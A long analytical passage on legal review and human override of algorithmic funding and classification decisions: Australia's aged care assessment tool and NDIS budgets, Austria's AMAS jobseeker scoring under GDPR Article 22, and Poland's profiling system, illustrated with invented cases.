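Anderson announced his investigation in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners supported it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed features of the programme that were "all too often accelerating decline", including flaws in the tool, long waits, rising prices and the fees that people pay towards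 their own care.

In a report published on 26 October 2026, Anderson concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. His central finding, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that current law does not let assessors replace a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. He also found that public information did not adequately explain how the answers produce a result.

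Anderson also criticised how the department described its testing. The department had cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian, he found there had been no meaningful consultation on the current model.

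He found that the department had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts, or checked that every assessor held the required clinical qualifications. These failures weaken the argument that assessors keep clinical judgement in the system by exercising it during the interview. If an assessor who is not trained to recognise early dementia enters a poor description of Joan, the algorithm will still apply the same formula to it.

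SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes one of the complaints, from a family who said their mother faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite having a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs. Her case involved priority as well as the level of funding, since a suitable package may be of little use if a person's condition worsens before it arrives.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or measure how often they were wrong. Anderson still said that many were inappropriate, presumably because of complaints and other evidence he had gathered. His report is strong evidence that the department built a system without adequate explanation, checks or means of correction. It does not establish whether level 3 is usually right for people like Joan, which is why he wanted an independent clinical evaluation.

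### Robodebt and the meaning of a black box

Anderson also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. Robodebt was an earlier automated system that incorrectly calculated people's debts to the government. One recommendation was that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review and an explanation in plain language, and that the business rules and algorithms should be public. The other was that a body should monitor and audit these decisions.

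The department knew about the first recommendation before the IAT's algorithm became binding. In the email of 19 October 2025, the official wrote that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later Anderson described the tool as a "technological black box". The official meant that someone with the equations could follow them, unlike the workings of some machine-learning models, while Anderson meant that people outside the department did not have the equations. West Virginia's home care participants also found that a simple formula can be kept secret.

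On 6 October 2026, shortly before the Ombudsman's report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce actual results. That is a sensible test, because if they can, an advocate could enter Joan's answers, check her level and show which answers affected it most.

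One of his ten recommendations is to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also asked for a comprehensive review of the assessment laws and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek review, and stronger audits. The department "noted" the recommendation on substituted decisions but did not accept it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

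### The department's argument for consistency

The department defends the binding level as fair between applicants. Money for aged care is limited, and if each assessor could raise a level, people with similar needs could receive different amounts depending on who visited them. An assessor who has just met a frail person may also find it hard to refuse them, and does not meet the others still waiting for funding. At a press conference transcribed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Minister Butler, doorstop* (2026), Aged Care Minister Sam Rae said that the tool was about "more equitable and more efficient outcomes" and claimed that it had shortened waits for an assessment and improved accuracy.

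The worry about discretion has some support. In the American bail study by Angelova and colleagues, most judges made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm. The researchers could check those decisions against what defendants later did. But nobody has published a similar check of IAT levels against what later happened to the people who received them, so there is no good evidence for Rae's claim about accuracy.

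Banning overrides may also make assessors' discretion harder to see. A nurse who is certain that Joan needs level 4 cannot choose it, but she can change her answer to a borderline question about bathing. The department can audit the written reason for an override, but it cannot tell a generous answer from any other. If many assessors did this, people with similar needs would again get different levels, and the department would refine its algorithm with distorted data.

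Overrides could also increase spending. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 390,000 people were on ongoing packages at the end of June 2026. If assessors raised one in ten of them by one level, the extra cost would be about $375 million a year, based on the average gap between levels. Rebekha Sharkie, a Centre Alliance member of parliament, said in Question Time that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the previous financial year, which Rae attributed to providers' limited capacity. Even so, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, and raising some people's levels could make others wait longer.

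This is a reason to control overrides, perhaps with a second clinician's approval or a list of permitted grounds like Michigan's. It does not seem enough to justify banning them, since the department already trusts assessors to override the tool for end-of-life and residential care, which also cost money.

### Separate routes for difficult cases

Since June 2026 the government has created exceptions one at a time. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly failed to account for how fast their condition could worsen. People with other fast-moving diseases still depend on the general algorithm. By August the ministers had also ordered a rapid review of how the system sets priorities.

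In July the government announced an escalation pathway that lets assessors refer complex cases to the department when the result seems wrong. Liao writes that assessors can change the system's inputs but that the algorithm still determines the final funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted the involvement of independent advocates and more detail on how to appeal. Anderson doubted that the pathway was enough.

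On 16 October the government announced a stronger review of certain decisions. This appears to be the exceptional circumstances route it expects to open in January 2027. If the department is right about section 81-10, a reviewer can choose a different level only if the Act or the rules are changed. Without that change, the new route could only reopen the answers, which an internal review can already do.

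The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027, more than a year after the binding levels took effect. The review could supply the clinical evidence that the Ombudsman did not collect.

### The Senate's proposals

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, has introduced a private member's bill to restore the override, allowing qualified assessors to change the algorithm's result if they judged it clinically inaccurate. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used (HelloCare, 2026). By June, several independents, whose votes could decide whether the bill passes, had publicly criticised the tool.

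In November 2026 a Senate committee inquiring into Support at Home published an interim report with 19 recommendations. The committee asked the government to change the law immediately so that a person could intervene at the point of assessment. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) confirms that the committee wanted clinicians to be able to override the algorithms. The committee's chair is a Greens senator, and Ruston said its findings supported her own party's position.

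The proposals differ in who could change a result and when.

| Measure | Who could change the result | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation pathway | Nobody directly; assessors can refer a case and revise the answers | Announced in July 2026 |
| Exceptional-circumstances route | A reviewer, whose powers are still unclear | Expected in January 2027 |
| Ruston's bill | A qualified assessor | Introduced by June 2026 |
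| Ombudsman's recommendation | An assessment delegate | Noted by the department in October 2026 |
| Senate committee's recommendation | A clinician, at the point of assessment | Made in November 2026 |

For Joan, an override at the point of assessment would be much quicker than any review. Her nurse could explain in writing why level 3 was too low, and Joan would not need to understand the algorithm, find an advocate or meet a 28-day deadline. If Joan disagreed with both the algorithm and the nurse, she would still need a reviewer or tribunal with the same power as the nurse to choose another level.

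Ruston's bill would also give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got the result wrong. Without this right, people who accepted a low level because nobody could change it might have to wait until their needs grew to be reassessed.

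## Australian disability support: what the appeal tribunal can change

Australians who think their disability funding is too low can ask a tribunal to set a different amount. A new planning model, due to start on 1 April 2027, will use a fixed method to calculate the amount from a needs assessment. Someone who wins an appeal under this model will usually get another assessment, which may not lead to more money.

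The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds personal care, equipment and other help for about 750,000 people and pays out more than 50 billion Australian dollars a year. The National Disability Insurance Agency runs it.

### How a planner sets the budget now

A planner at the agency prepares a plan with the participant and decides which supports are "reasonable and necessary". The planner considers whether each support is effective and good value, what relatives can be expected to do, and whether another public service should pay. The plan groups the approved supports and sets an amount of funding for each group, and the total is the sum of these amounts.

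Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reports that computer tools already draft and cost plans, which staff can amend before making them final.

A participant who disagrees with the plan can ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which also hears aged care appeals. The tribunal can decide afresh which supports are reasonable and necessary, and change the plan. In the year to June 2025 it received 7,132 new cases about the agency's decisions, 76 per cent more than the year before. According to Lyons, the decision changed in 73 per cent of cases. The agency may have agreed to some of these changes before a hearing, so the figure is not a measure of how often tribunal members rejected a plan.

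### From a needs assessment to a budget

In September 2025 the government announced that it would use a needs assessment tool called I-CAN, short for Instrument for Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. A senior agency manager, Desmond Lee, described the planned process to staff that November:

1. An assessor has a "guided semi-structured conversation" with the participant and uses a questionnaire about their home and personal circumstances.
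2. If the person has more complex needs, such as changes to their home, the assessor can arrange further assessments.
3. The assessor checks the information with the participant and enters it in I-CAN.
4. The agency calculates a budget from the assessment.
5. Another official, called a delegate, accepts the assessment or asks for a new one.

I-CAN measures needs, and a separate method in the scheme's rules must convert those needs into a funding amount. Australian disability services have used I-CAN for 20 years, but that experience cannot show whether the new method will give people enough funding.

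The assessors will be public servants, recruited at first from within the agency. Lee said a background in a health profession such as physiotherapy was "highly desirable but not mandatory". The Centre for Disability Studies, which helped develop I-CAN and accredits its assessors, normally requires them to have a clinical or similar qualification, though it considers other applicants individually.

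### What officials said and what the law provides

Much of what the public knows about appeals under the new model comes from Lee's online briefing for several hundred Queensland staff on 13 November 2025, which Lyons reported three weeks later. Lee was passing on advice from the agency's lawyers. The relevant sections of the law were already in force and appear in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013* (2025), a compilation dated 1 November 2025.

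| Subject | What managers told staff | What the Act provided |
|---|---|---|
| Staff discretion | A delegate cannot alter the budget, only ask for a new assessment | The agency must calculate the total from the assessment report, using the method in the rules |
| The tribunal | It can order another assessment, which the agency must carry out | It has the powers of the agency's chief executive, and must arrange another assessment if satisfied that one is needed |
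| Medical evidence | Staff need not consider independent evidence | The assessment must take account of reports the agency asked for, and may take account of others in its records |

The Act supports the managers' main point. The tribunal has the same powers as the chief executive, so neither can choose a different total from the one the method produces. This makes the budget binding, like the funding levels in aged care.

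In two respects, the Act is less restrictive than the briefing suggests. Lee described the tribunal as sending a plan back to the agency, but the Act does not clearly require this. The tribunal might instead arrange a new assessment, wait for the report, apply the method and change the plan itself. It could presumably also correct a budget if the agency had applied the method wrongly. Lee also said the agency had to conduct the new assessment "by law", but the section on assessments only requires the chief executive to arrange one. Any rule against using an outside assessor would have to come from elsewhere, such as the scheme's rules.

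Those rules could also weaken the tribunal's main remedy. Under the Act, they can specify when the chief executive must or must not order a replacement assessment, and the tribunal would have to follow them too.

In a January 2026 fact sheet, the health department took a similar position to Lee's, calling the assessment "an input into the decision to approve a plan". A participant could therefore appeal against the plan but not against the assessment alone. In a University of Technology Sydney submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) also understood this to mean that the tribunal could no longer change a plan directly.

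### One dispute under both models

Leo, an invented participant aged 29, has a brain injury and epilepsy. His plan pays for 20 hours of help a week at $70 an hour, or $72,800 a year. He says he needs 28 hours, which would cost $101,920, because he often has seizures in the evening and is not safe alone. His neurologist agrees.

Under the current model, Leo can take the neurologist's report to the tribunal. If the tribunal finds that 28 hours are reasonable and necessary, it can put them in his plan.

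Now suppose that the new method has produced the same $72,800. What Leo can obtain depends on what went wrong.

| Leo's complaint | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| The agency missed his evening seizures | The tribunal can fund 28 hours | The tribunal can order a new assessment, which may lead to a larger budget |
| The agency made a mistake in its calculation | The tribunal can fund 28 hours | The tribunal can presumably correct the calculation |
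| The agency recorded everything correctly, but 20 hours are too few | The tribunal can fund 28 hours | Probably nothing |

In the first case, Leo wins but must wait for another assessor. She might record the seizures, and the method might then produce $95,000. Or she might agree with the first assessor, and Leo would have to appeal again. New York prisoners face a similar problem when a court orders a new parole interview. Lee told staff that the internal review would involve another assessment with the same tool, so Leo would already have been reassessed at least once.

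In the third case, a new assessment would not help, because the original answers were already correct. The tribunal could accept the neurologist's report in full and still have to approve $72,800, as happened in hearings about Washington's home care formula. Leo's remaining option would be to ask a court to rule the method unlawful. The Act requires the minister to be satisfied that the method adequately allows for the variety of factors that affect people's needs, so a court might examine whether the minister had properly considered people like Leo.

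The tribunal would keep some influence over how Leo could spend his budget. For example, the Act lets the agency restrict part of the money to particular supports if he would otherwise be likely to come to harm. The tribunal could presumably lift that restriction, but this would not pay for his evening support.

The new model will roll out in stages, so for a time two people with similar needs could have different appeal rights because only one has moved to it.

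### The 2026 act and decisions made by computer

The 2026 bill to amend the scheme made changes to help introduce the binding budget but did not create it. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website, NDIS (2026). It is now Act No. 66 of 2026. The agency had planned to introduce the new planning model in mid-2026. The date is now 1 April 2027, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026).

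The law lets the agency's chief executive arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, including some that call for judgement. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes these powers as they stood after the House of Representatives amended the bill. The department's summary of the Senate's later amendments lists no change to them.

A program may make a decision that calls for judgement only under a published procedure that works like a decision tree, where certain objective facts always lead to a yes and certain others always lead to a no. For example, a program could approve a cheap item of equipment that is on an approved list and matches the participant's plan. A person must decide any case the procedure doesn't settle.

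The act allows computers to make decisions mainly about claims and payments. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day and could not check them all by hand. The government left out the sections on needs assessments and new budgets because it had not finished designing the process. The minister can add them later through a legislative instrument, which either house of Parliament can disallow.

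Leo's budget could be computed and binding even if the minister never does this. According to the memorandum, the agency does not need the new powers when a program only helps an official, for instance by performing calculations. An official could therefore approve a total that a program had worked out and the official had no power to change. Legally, a person would have made the decision, so the act's safeguards, such as telling people that a computer made the decision, might not apply.

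### Substitution and the limits on review

If a computer-made decision is not "correct or preferable", the chief executive may replace it and backdate the new decision to the day of the original. The law does not list permitted grounds for this override, but only the chief executive may use it.

Brennan and colleagues objected that ordinary staff would be unable to correct a wrong decision themselves, that requests would pile up in one office, and that nobody could compel the chief executive to consider them. They wanted officers to have the same power as the chief executive. Their objection is strong because there are so many claims that even a tiny error rate would produce far more mistakes than one person could examine. The requirement does make one senior official clearly responsible for the system, but the government could have kept that responsibility and still let staff correct errors.

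They also warned that the bill might prevent internal reviews. The law treats a computer's decision as the chief executive's own, and the scheme's legislation bars people from reviewing decisions they were involved in making. According to the memorandum, a specific clause resolves this by letting the chief executive review these decisions personally.

The memorandum says that rights to have the tribunal reconsider a decision "remain unchanged". This is accurate for computer-made decisions, because anyone who could have appealed against an official's decision can still appeal if a program made it. The act creates no new right of appeal, and preserving existing rights does not give the tribunal more power over a budget that the method determines.

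Parliament made some changes in response to criticism. The agency must publish a proposed decision procedure seven days before adopting it. An independent review must examine the act's effect on appeal rights, but the government's documents give different dates. The memorandum ties it to a review that must start in October 2027, while the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives 2029. The Senate also agreed that if the agency has not decided a request for a new plan assessment within 90 days, the request counts as refused, so the participant can seek a review instead of waiting.

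Another Senate amendment lets the chief executive use judgement to reduce a new plan's funding after the agency has calculated the budget, if the participant has received compensation. This power stops the scheme from paying for something that compensation already covers, and the department calls it very narrow. But it also shows that the government was willing to allow discretion after the calculation to reduce a budget, while Leo has no equivalent way to ask for a larger one.

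### Consistency, cost and medical evidence

Like the health department in aged care, the agency argues that the new model will reduce human error and make plans more consistent. A 2023 independent review of the scheme had called for a simpler and fairer process. The high rate of decisions changed on appeal could support the agency's argument, since it may partly reflect inconsistent planning. Brennan and colleagues instead conclude from the same rate that the tribunal is an essential safeguard. Both could be right, because better first decisions would reduce the number of appeals without making the remaining ones less important.

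Cost is another reason. National Cabinet, where federal and state leaders meet, wants to reduce the scheme's annual cost growth to 5 or 6 per cent, or lower. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reports that the May budget forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years from the wider cuts. That figure does not show how much the new planning method would save. A method in the rules would give the government much firmer control over total spending than thousands of separate judgements by planners and tribunal members. Controlling spending is a legitimate aim for a public scheme, but it gives the government a reason to keep the method's results low, which makes an independent check more valuable.

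The agency also says participants will no longer have to spend time and money collecting medical reports. This would help people who cannot afford a specialist, and who may currently get less support than others with the same needs. But the agency could stop demanding reports and still promise to read any that participants send. One staff member at the briefing worried that the assessment might miss some needs while the agency had "no obligation to consider independent evidence".

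Disability rights groups asked for more detail on how the agency would treat such evidence, what training assessors would have, and how people could appeal. An assessor without clinical training may not know what to ask someone with a rare condition, and a specialist's report could fill that gap. Brennan and colleagues also cite reports that nobody had tested the tool on people with a variety of disabilities. Anyone who appeals may also lose the promised saving. Lee said a participant could bring further information to convince the tribunal that an assessment was wrong, and for Leo that would probably mean paying for the neurologist's report after all.

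An agency spokesperson told Lyons that the model was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues replied that human involvement makes a system less automated only if the person has real power over the outcome. Their test seems better for appeals. Leo's assessor can influence his budget through the answers she records, but neither the official who approves his plan nor the tribunal member who hears his case can decide that the resulting amount is too low.

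The government has accepted the need for exceptions in another part of the same act, which lets the minister reduce funding for certain kinds of support across many plans at once. After criticism, the Senate added a safeguard for people who need continuous 24-hour care. They can apply within 90 days of a cut reaching their plan, and the agency can increase their funding if necessary to maintain that care. If computed budgets had a similar exception that the tribunal could apply, Leo could argue that 20 hours are unsafe even though every answer in his assessment is correct.

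## Austria: jobseeker scores and the European test of who decides

European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, so a European agency may have to prove that its officials really decide. Austria's employment service spent five years in litigation over this. It had built a statistical model to sort jobseekers into three groups, and it told its advisers that they made the final choice of group. A regulator and two courts disagreed about what would prove that the advisers really decided. The service won in September 2025, long after it had deleted the system.

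### Three groups of jobseekers

Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) began work on the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) in 2016 and planned to make its advisers use it from 1 January 2021. According to the country's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the model estimated how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a set number of days within a set period. In the developers' 2018 documentation, "high" meant that a jobseeker had a more than 66 per cent chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months. "Low" meant a less than 25 per cent chance of working at least 180 days in two years, and everyone else was "medium".

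The model used age group, sex, citizenship, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, work history, the local labour market and the time since the person registered. *Information That Matters* (2024) lists care duties as an input only for women.

The service meant to spend most on the medium group. It expected people in the high group to find work quickly with little help. People in the low group could still use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not the expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) adds that the service would have referred the low group to another facility.

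This makes the effect of a biased score hard to predict. A woman gets more help if her sex lowers her score from high to medium, but she loses access to the best training if it lowers her score from medium to low.

Eva is an invented jobseeker, a 52-year-old shop manager with a bad back. AMAS puts her in the low group. She wants a costly course in payroll accounting, and a local firm has promised to hire her if she completes it. The model does not count the firm's promise, or her motivation, debts or housing. Her adviser must discuss the result with her and may then move her to the medium group, so the score is formally advisory. If Eva disagrees with the adviser's view of her chances, the adviser must record that in her support plan. But Austrian law does not entitle her to any particular plan, so she can't claim the course as a right.

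### Article 22 and the ban of 2020

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. Even if nobody complains, a decision that meets these conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and protects the person's rights.

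A definition that depends on the word "solely" fits a system like AMAS badly. *When is a decision automated?* argues more generally that such legal categories miss much of what happens when software assists officials without replacing them.

Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS on 16 August 2020. The ban would take effect the following January unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that no statute specifically authorised the profiling, and it also treated AMAS as an automated decision under Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but it thought the service could depart from those guidelines and that nobody outside could enforce them. It also could not rule out that some advisers would simply adopt the score.

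The Federal Administrative Court set a much lower standard when it overturned the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and it accepted written rules as enough to show that advisers would intervene. The authority had warned that shorter appointments would lead advisers to accept the score routinely. The court answered that this concerned whether staff followed the rules, which it did not have to decide.

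That answer let the service prove its case with a document. On this view, even if Eva's adviser had only ten minutes and had never changed a jobseeker's group, the decision would still have been the adviser's.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice changed the test on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates how likely someone is to repay a loan and sends the score to a bank, which decides whether to lend. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

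The judges wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Customers could not then use Article 22 to get an explanation of the score, because the bank generally did not know the formula and SCHUFA, which did, would not have made a decision.

The evidence in the case was weaker than the test required. "Draws strongly" describes deference to the score, but the finding that banks refuse nearly all low scorers is only an agreement rate. A bank might have refused many of them anyway because of their income or debts.

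A customer can rarely find out whether a score caused a refusal. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice eased this problem on 21 October 2026. Courts will now presume that the score caused the refusal if the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. The same judgments give the right to a detailed account of the formula only to people whom a score has already harmed.

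### One agency in both roles

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the European court's SCHUFA judgment to AMAS two weeks after it was issued. The judgment fits AMAS imperfectly, because the employment service both calculated the score and chose the jobseeker's group. A jobseeker could have asked the same agency about both, so there was no gap like the one between SCHUFA and the bank. The service could therefore have argued that the European judges' main reason did not apply to it.

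The court extended the rule anyway. It reasoned that separating the score from the decision may be only a formality, and that the score could still be the decision even though advisers had the final say. This seems right, because otherwise any agency could escape Article 22 by asking an employee to confirm each result, and having the scorer and the employee in the same agency would not make the person scored any better off.

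The court agreed with the service that existing law already allowed it to use the data, including health data, to assess someone's chances of finding work. But if AMAS counted as an automated decision, the service needed a law that authorised such decisions, and the court found none in the employment service statute.

The lower court had found that guidelines and training would stop advisers from accepting scores unquestioningly. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof replied that this might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but that the score could still be decisive. It did not rule that AMAS was an automated decision, but sent the case back for a hearing to establish how advisers would use AMAS, including which other factors they would consider and to what extent.

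The new test is closer to what matters to a jobseeker, but it has no clear threshold. Suppose advisers would put 30 of 100 people like Eva in the low group without a score, and 45 with one. The score would be decisive for the extra 15 people. It is unclear whether that is enough to make the whole system an automated decision. The Wisconsin judges in *Loomis* had the same trouble with the word "determinative".

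### What satisfied the court in 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again annulled the ban. This time it looked at the arrangements in detail. As PPC Land reports, it relied on these findings:

- advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing their chances;
- training told them to look for things the model left out, such as motivation, housing, debts and the details of a qualification;
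- they were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from a score they thought wrong;
- the software could not overwrite their correction;
- they could read an explanation of each classification and ask a specialist in the office to check it;
- managers could track corrections and step in if someone accepted scores routinely;
- each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

These are real differences from a bank that refuses almost every low scorer. An adviser with this training would probably have asked Eva about the job offer and could have acted on the answer.

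Most of the findings, however, concern what advisers were able to do, not what they would actually do. The court said there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive, but the data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computed recommendation. Kentucky's judges were also free to reject the recommendations they received, and those recommendations still influenced them. Because the Austrian system never went into compulsory use, the lack of such indications is weak evidence of how advisers would treat the score.

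The service began a pilot in late 2018, which may have produced better evidence. But the ban also covered storing the data, and the service had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. If that included the pilot's records, the ban removed the best means of testing the authority's suspicion. A randomised trial would have tested that suspicion more directly than five years of litigation did.

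The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. Johannes Kopf, the head of the employment service, said the service had lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million and would not revive AMAS.

### Poland's unchanged profiles

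Polish job centres used a similar system from 2014 to 2019. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers into a computer, each worth 0 to 8 points. According to GISWatch, a digital rights review, the total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined which kinds of help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. People in the third had the least chance of help, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed there.

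Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. Its 2015 report is the usual source for the claim that clerks changed the computed profile in only 0.58 per cent of cases. At that rate, clerks would have changed 58 results among 10,000 people, about 3,300 of whom would have been in the third profile. Even if every change had moved someone out of the third profile, fewer than 2 per cent of the people in it would have benefited.

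Accounts of the Polish system usually give three reasons for the low figure: clerks lacked time to consider the details, feared trouble with their supervisors, and believed that the computer's result was objective. The last reason probably explains less than the others, because staff who think poorly of a tool don't usually defer to it out of trust. In the government's own evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. HIIG also reports that the rules made a person's category difficult to change, so the figure is low partly because clerks lacked the practical authority to change it.

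The 0.58 per cent figure also doesn't measure everything the clerks contributed. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* found that using the tool required a great deal of discretionary judgement about people, which no legal rule governed. Australian aged care assessors can record a vague answer generously instead of entering an override, and an Austrian clerk who wanted a different profile could presumably do the same. Some unemployed people also tried to game the questions. For someone who got a bad profile, the clerks' hidden discretion was worse than an open override, because it left no stated reason to challenge.

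Panoptykon called for a right to appeal against the category, but the case that ended the system had a narrower basis. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner objected that the statute itself should have listed the data used for profiling, and the Constitutional Tribunal agreed in 2018. Austria's service survived a similar objection because its statute did list the data. Neither ruling settled whether the scores were any good. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (2021), a statistical study, later concluded that Poland's algorithm failed basic standards for data quality and modelling.

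### What regulators look for

European regulators said in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying a profile without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. In its guidance on AI, the British regulator adds that reviewers should weigh the recommendation against other factors. If they routinely agree with it and cannot show that they assessed it, the decision may count as solely automated. The Dutch authority also drew attention to time pressure in its 2025 work on the subject.

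The Austrian and Polish systems compare as follows.

| Criterion | Austria (planned use) | Poland (actual use) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Advisers could correct any score, and the software could not reverse the correction | Clerks could change a profile, but the rules made it difficult |
| Competence | Training covered what the model left out | Clerks were often confused about the system |
| Time | An interview with every jobseeker, though the regulator feared shorter ones | Clerks reportedly had too little |
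| Information | An explanation of each score and a specialist to check it | A computer-based interview, with wide discretion over the answers |
| Changed outcomes | Managers would have tracked corrections | 0.58 per cent of profiles |

Changed outcomes are the hardest criterion to use fairly, because how often staff agree with the score does not measure how much they defer to it. A regulator could learn more by sampling cases whose files contained strong evidence against the score and checking how often staff noticed that evidence.

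Britain has since put the idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The act lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful, but it doesn't list the criteria in the table.

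The act also relaxes the old ban on significant decisions made by computer alone. Organisations may now make such decisions in most cases if they tell the person affected and let that person make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and these limits would apply to a system like AMAS.

In both British and EU law, these safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. If Eva's adviser really decides, data protection law gives her no right to contest the decision. This creates an odd incentive, because an agency that proves meaningful involvement also frees itself from a duty to hear her objections. The Austrian service did offer an interview and an ombudsman, but it could have withdrawn them more easily than a statutory right.

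A government can also avoid the question by authorising automated decisions. An Austrian bill would do this for official decisions, according to the campaign group epicenter.works (2026). The country's chamber of commerce says the bill is for simple, standardised mass procedures, but the group says the text contains no such limit. The bill might not have covered AMAS, because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that advising jobseekers is a service, not an exercise of official authority. Any such law must still include the safeguards that Article 22 requires.

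### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

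The list resembles the Austrian court's findings and shares their weakness. It covers what staff are able to do but sets no test of whether their oversight improves decisions.

The act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services. A successor to AMAS might be on that list if it restricted access to training. Poland's points table might not count as AI, because the act excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. But in practice the table gave clerks less freedom than advisers were promised under AMAS.

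These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the main ones to 2 December 2027. From then, someone in Eva's position could ask the agency for a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affected her. This right, in Article 86, applies even if the decision was not solely automated. It would help her show an ombudsman or a court what the score had left out, but it would not entitle her to a new decision.
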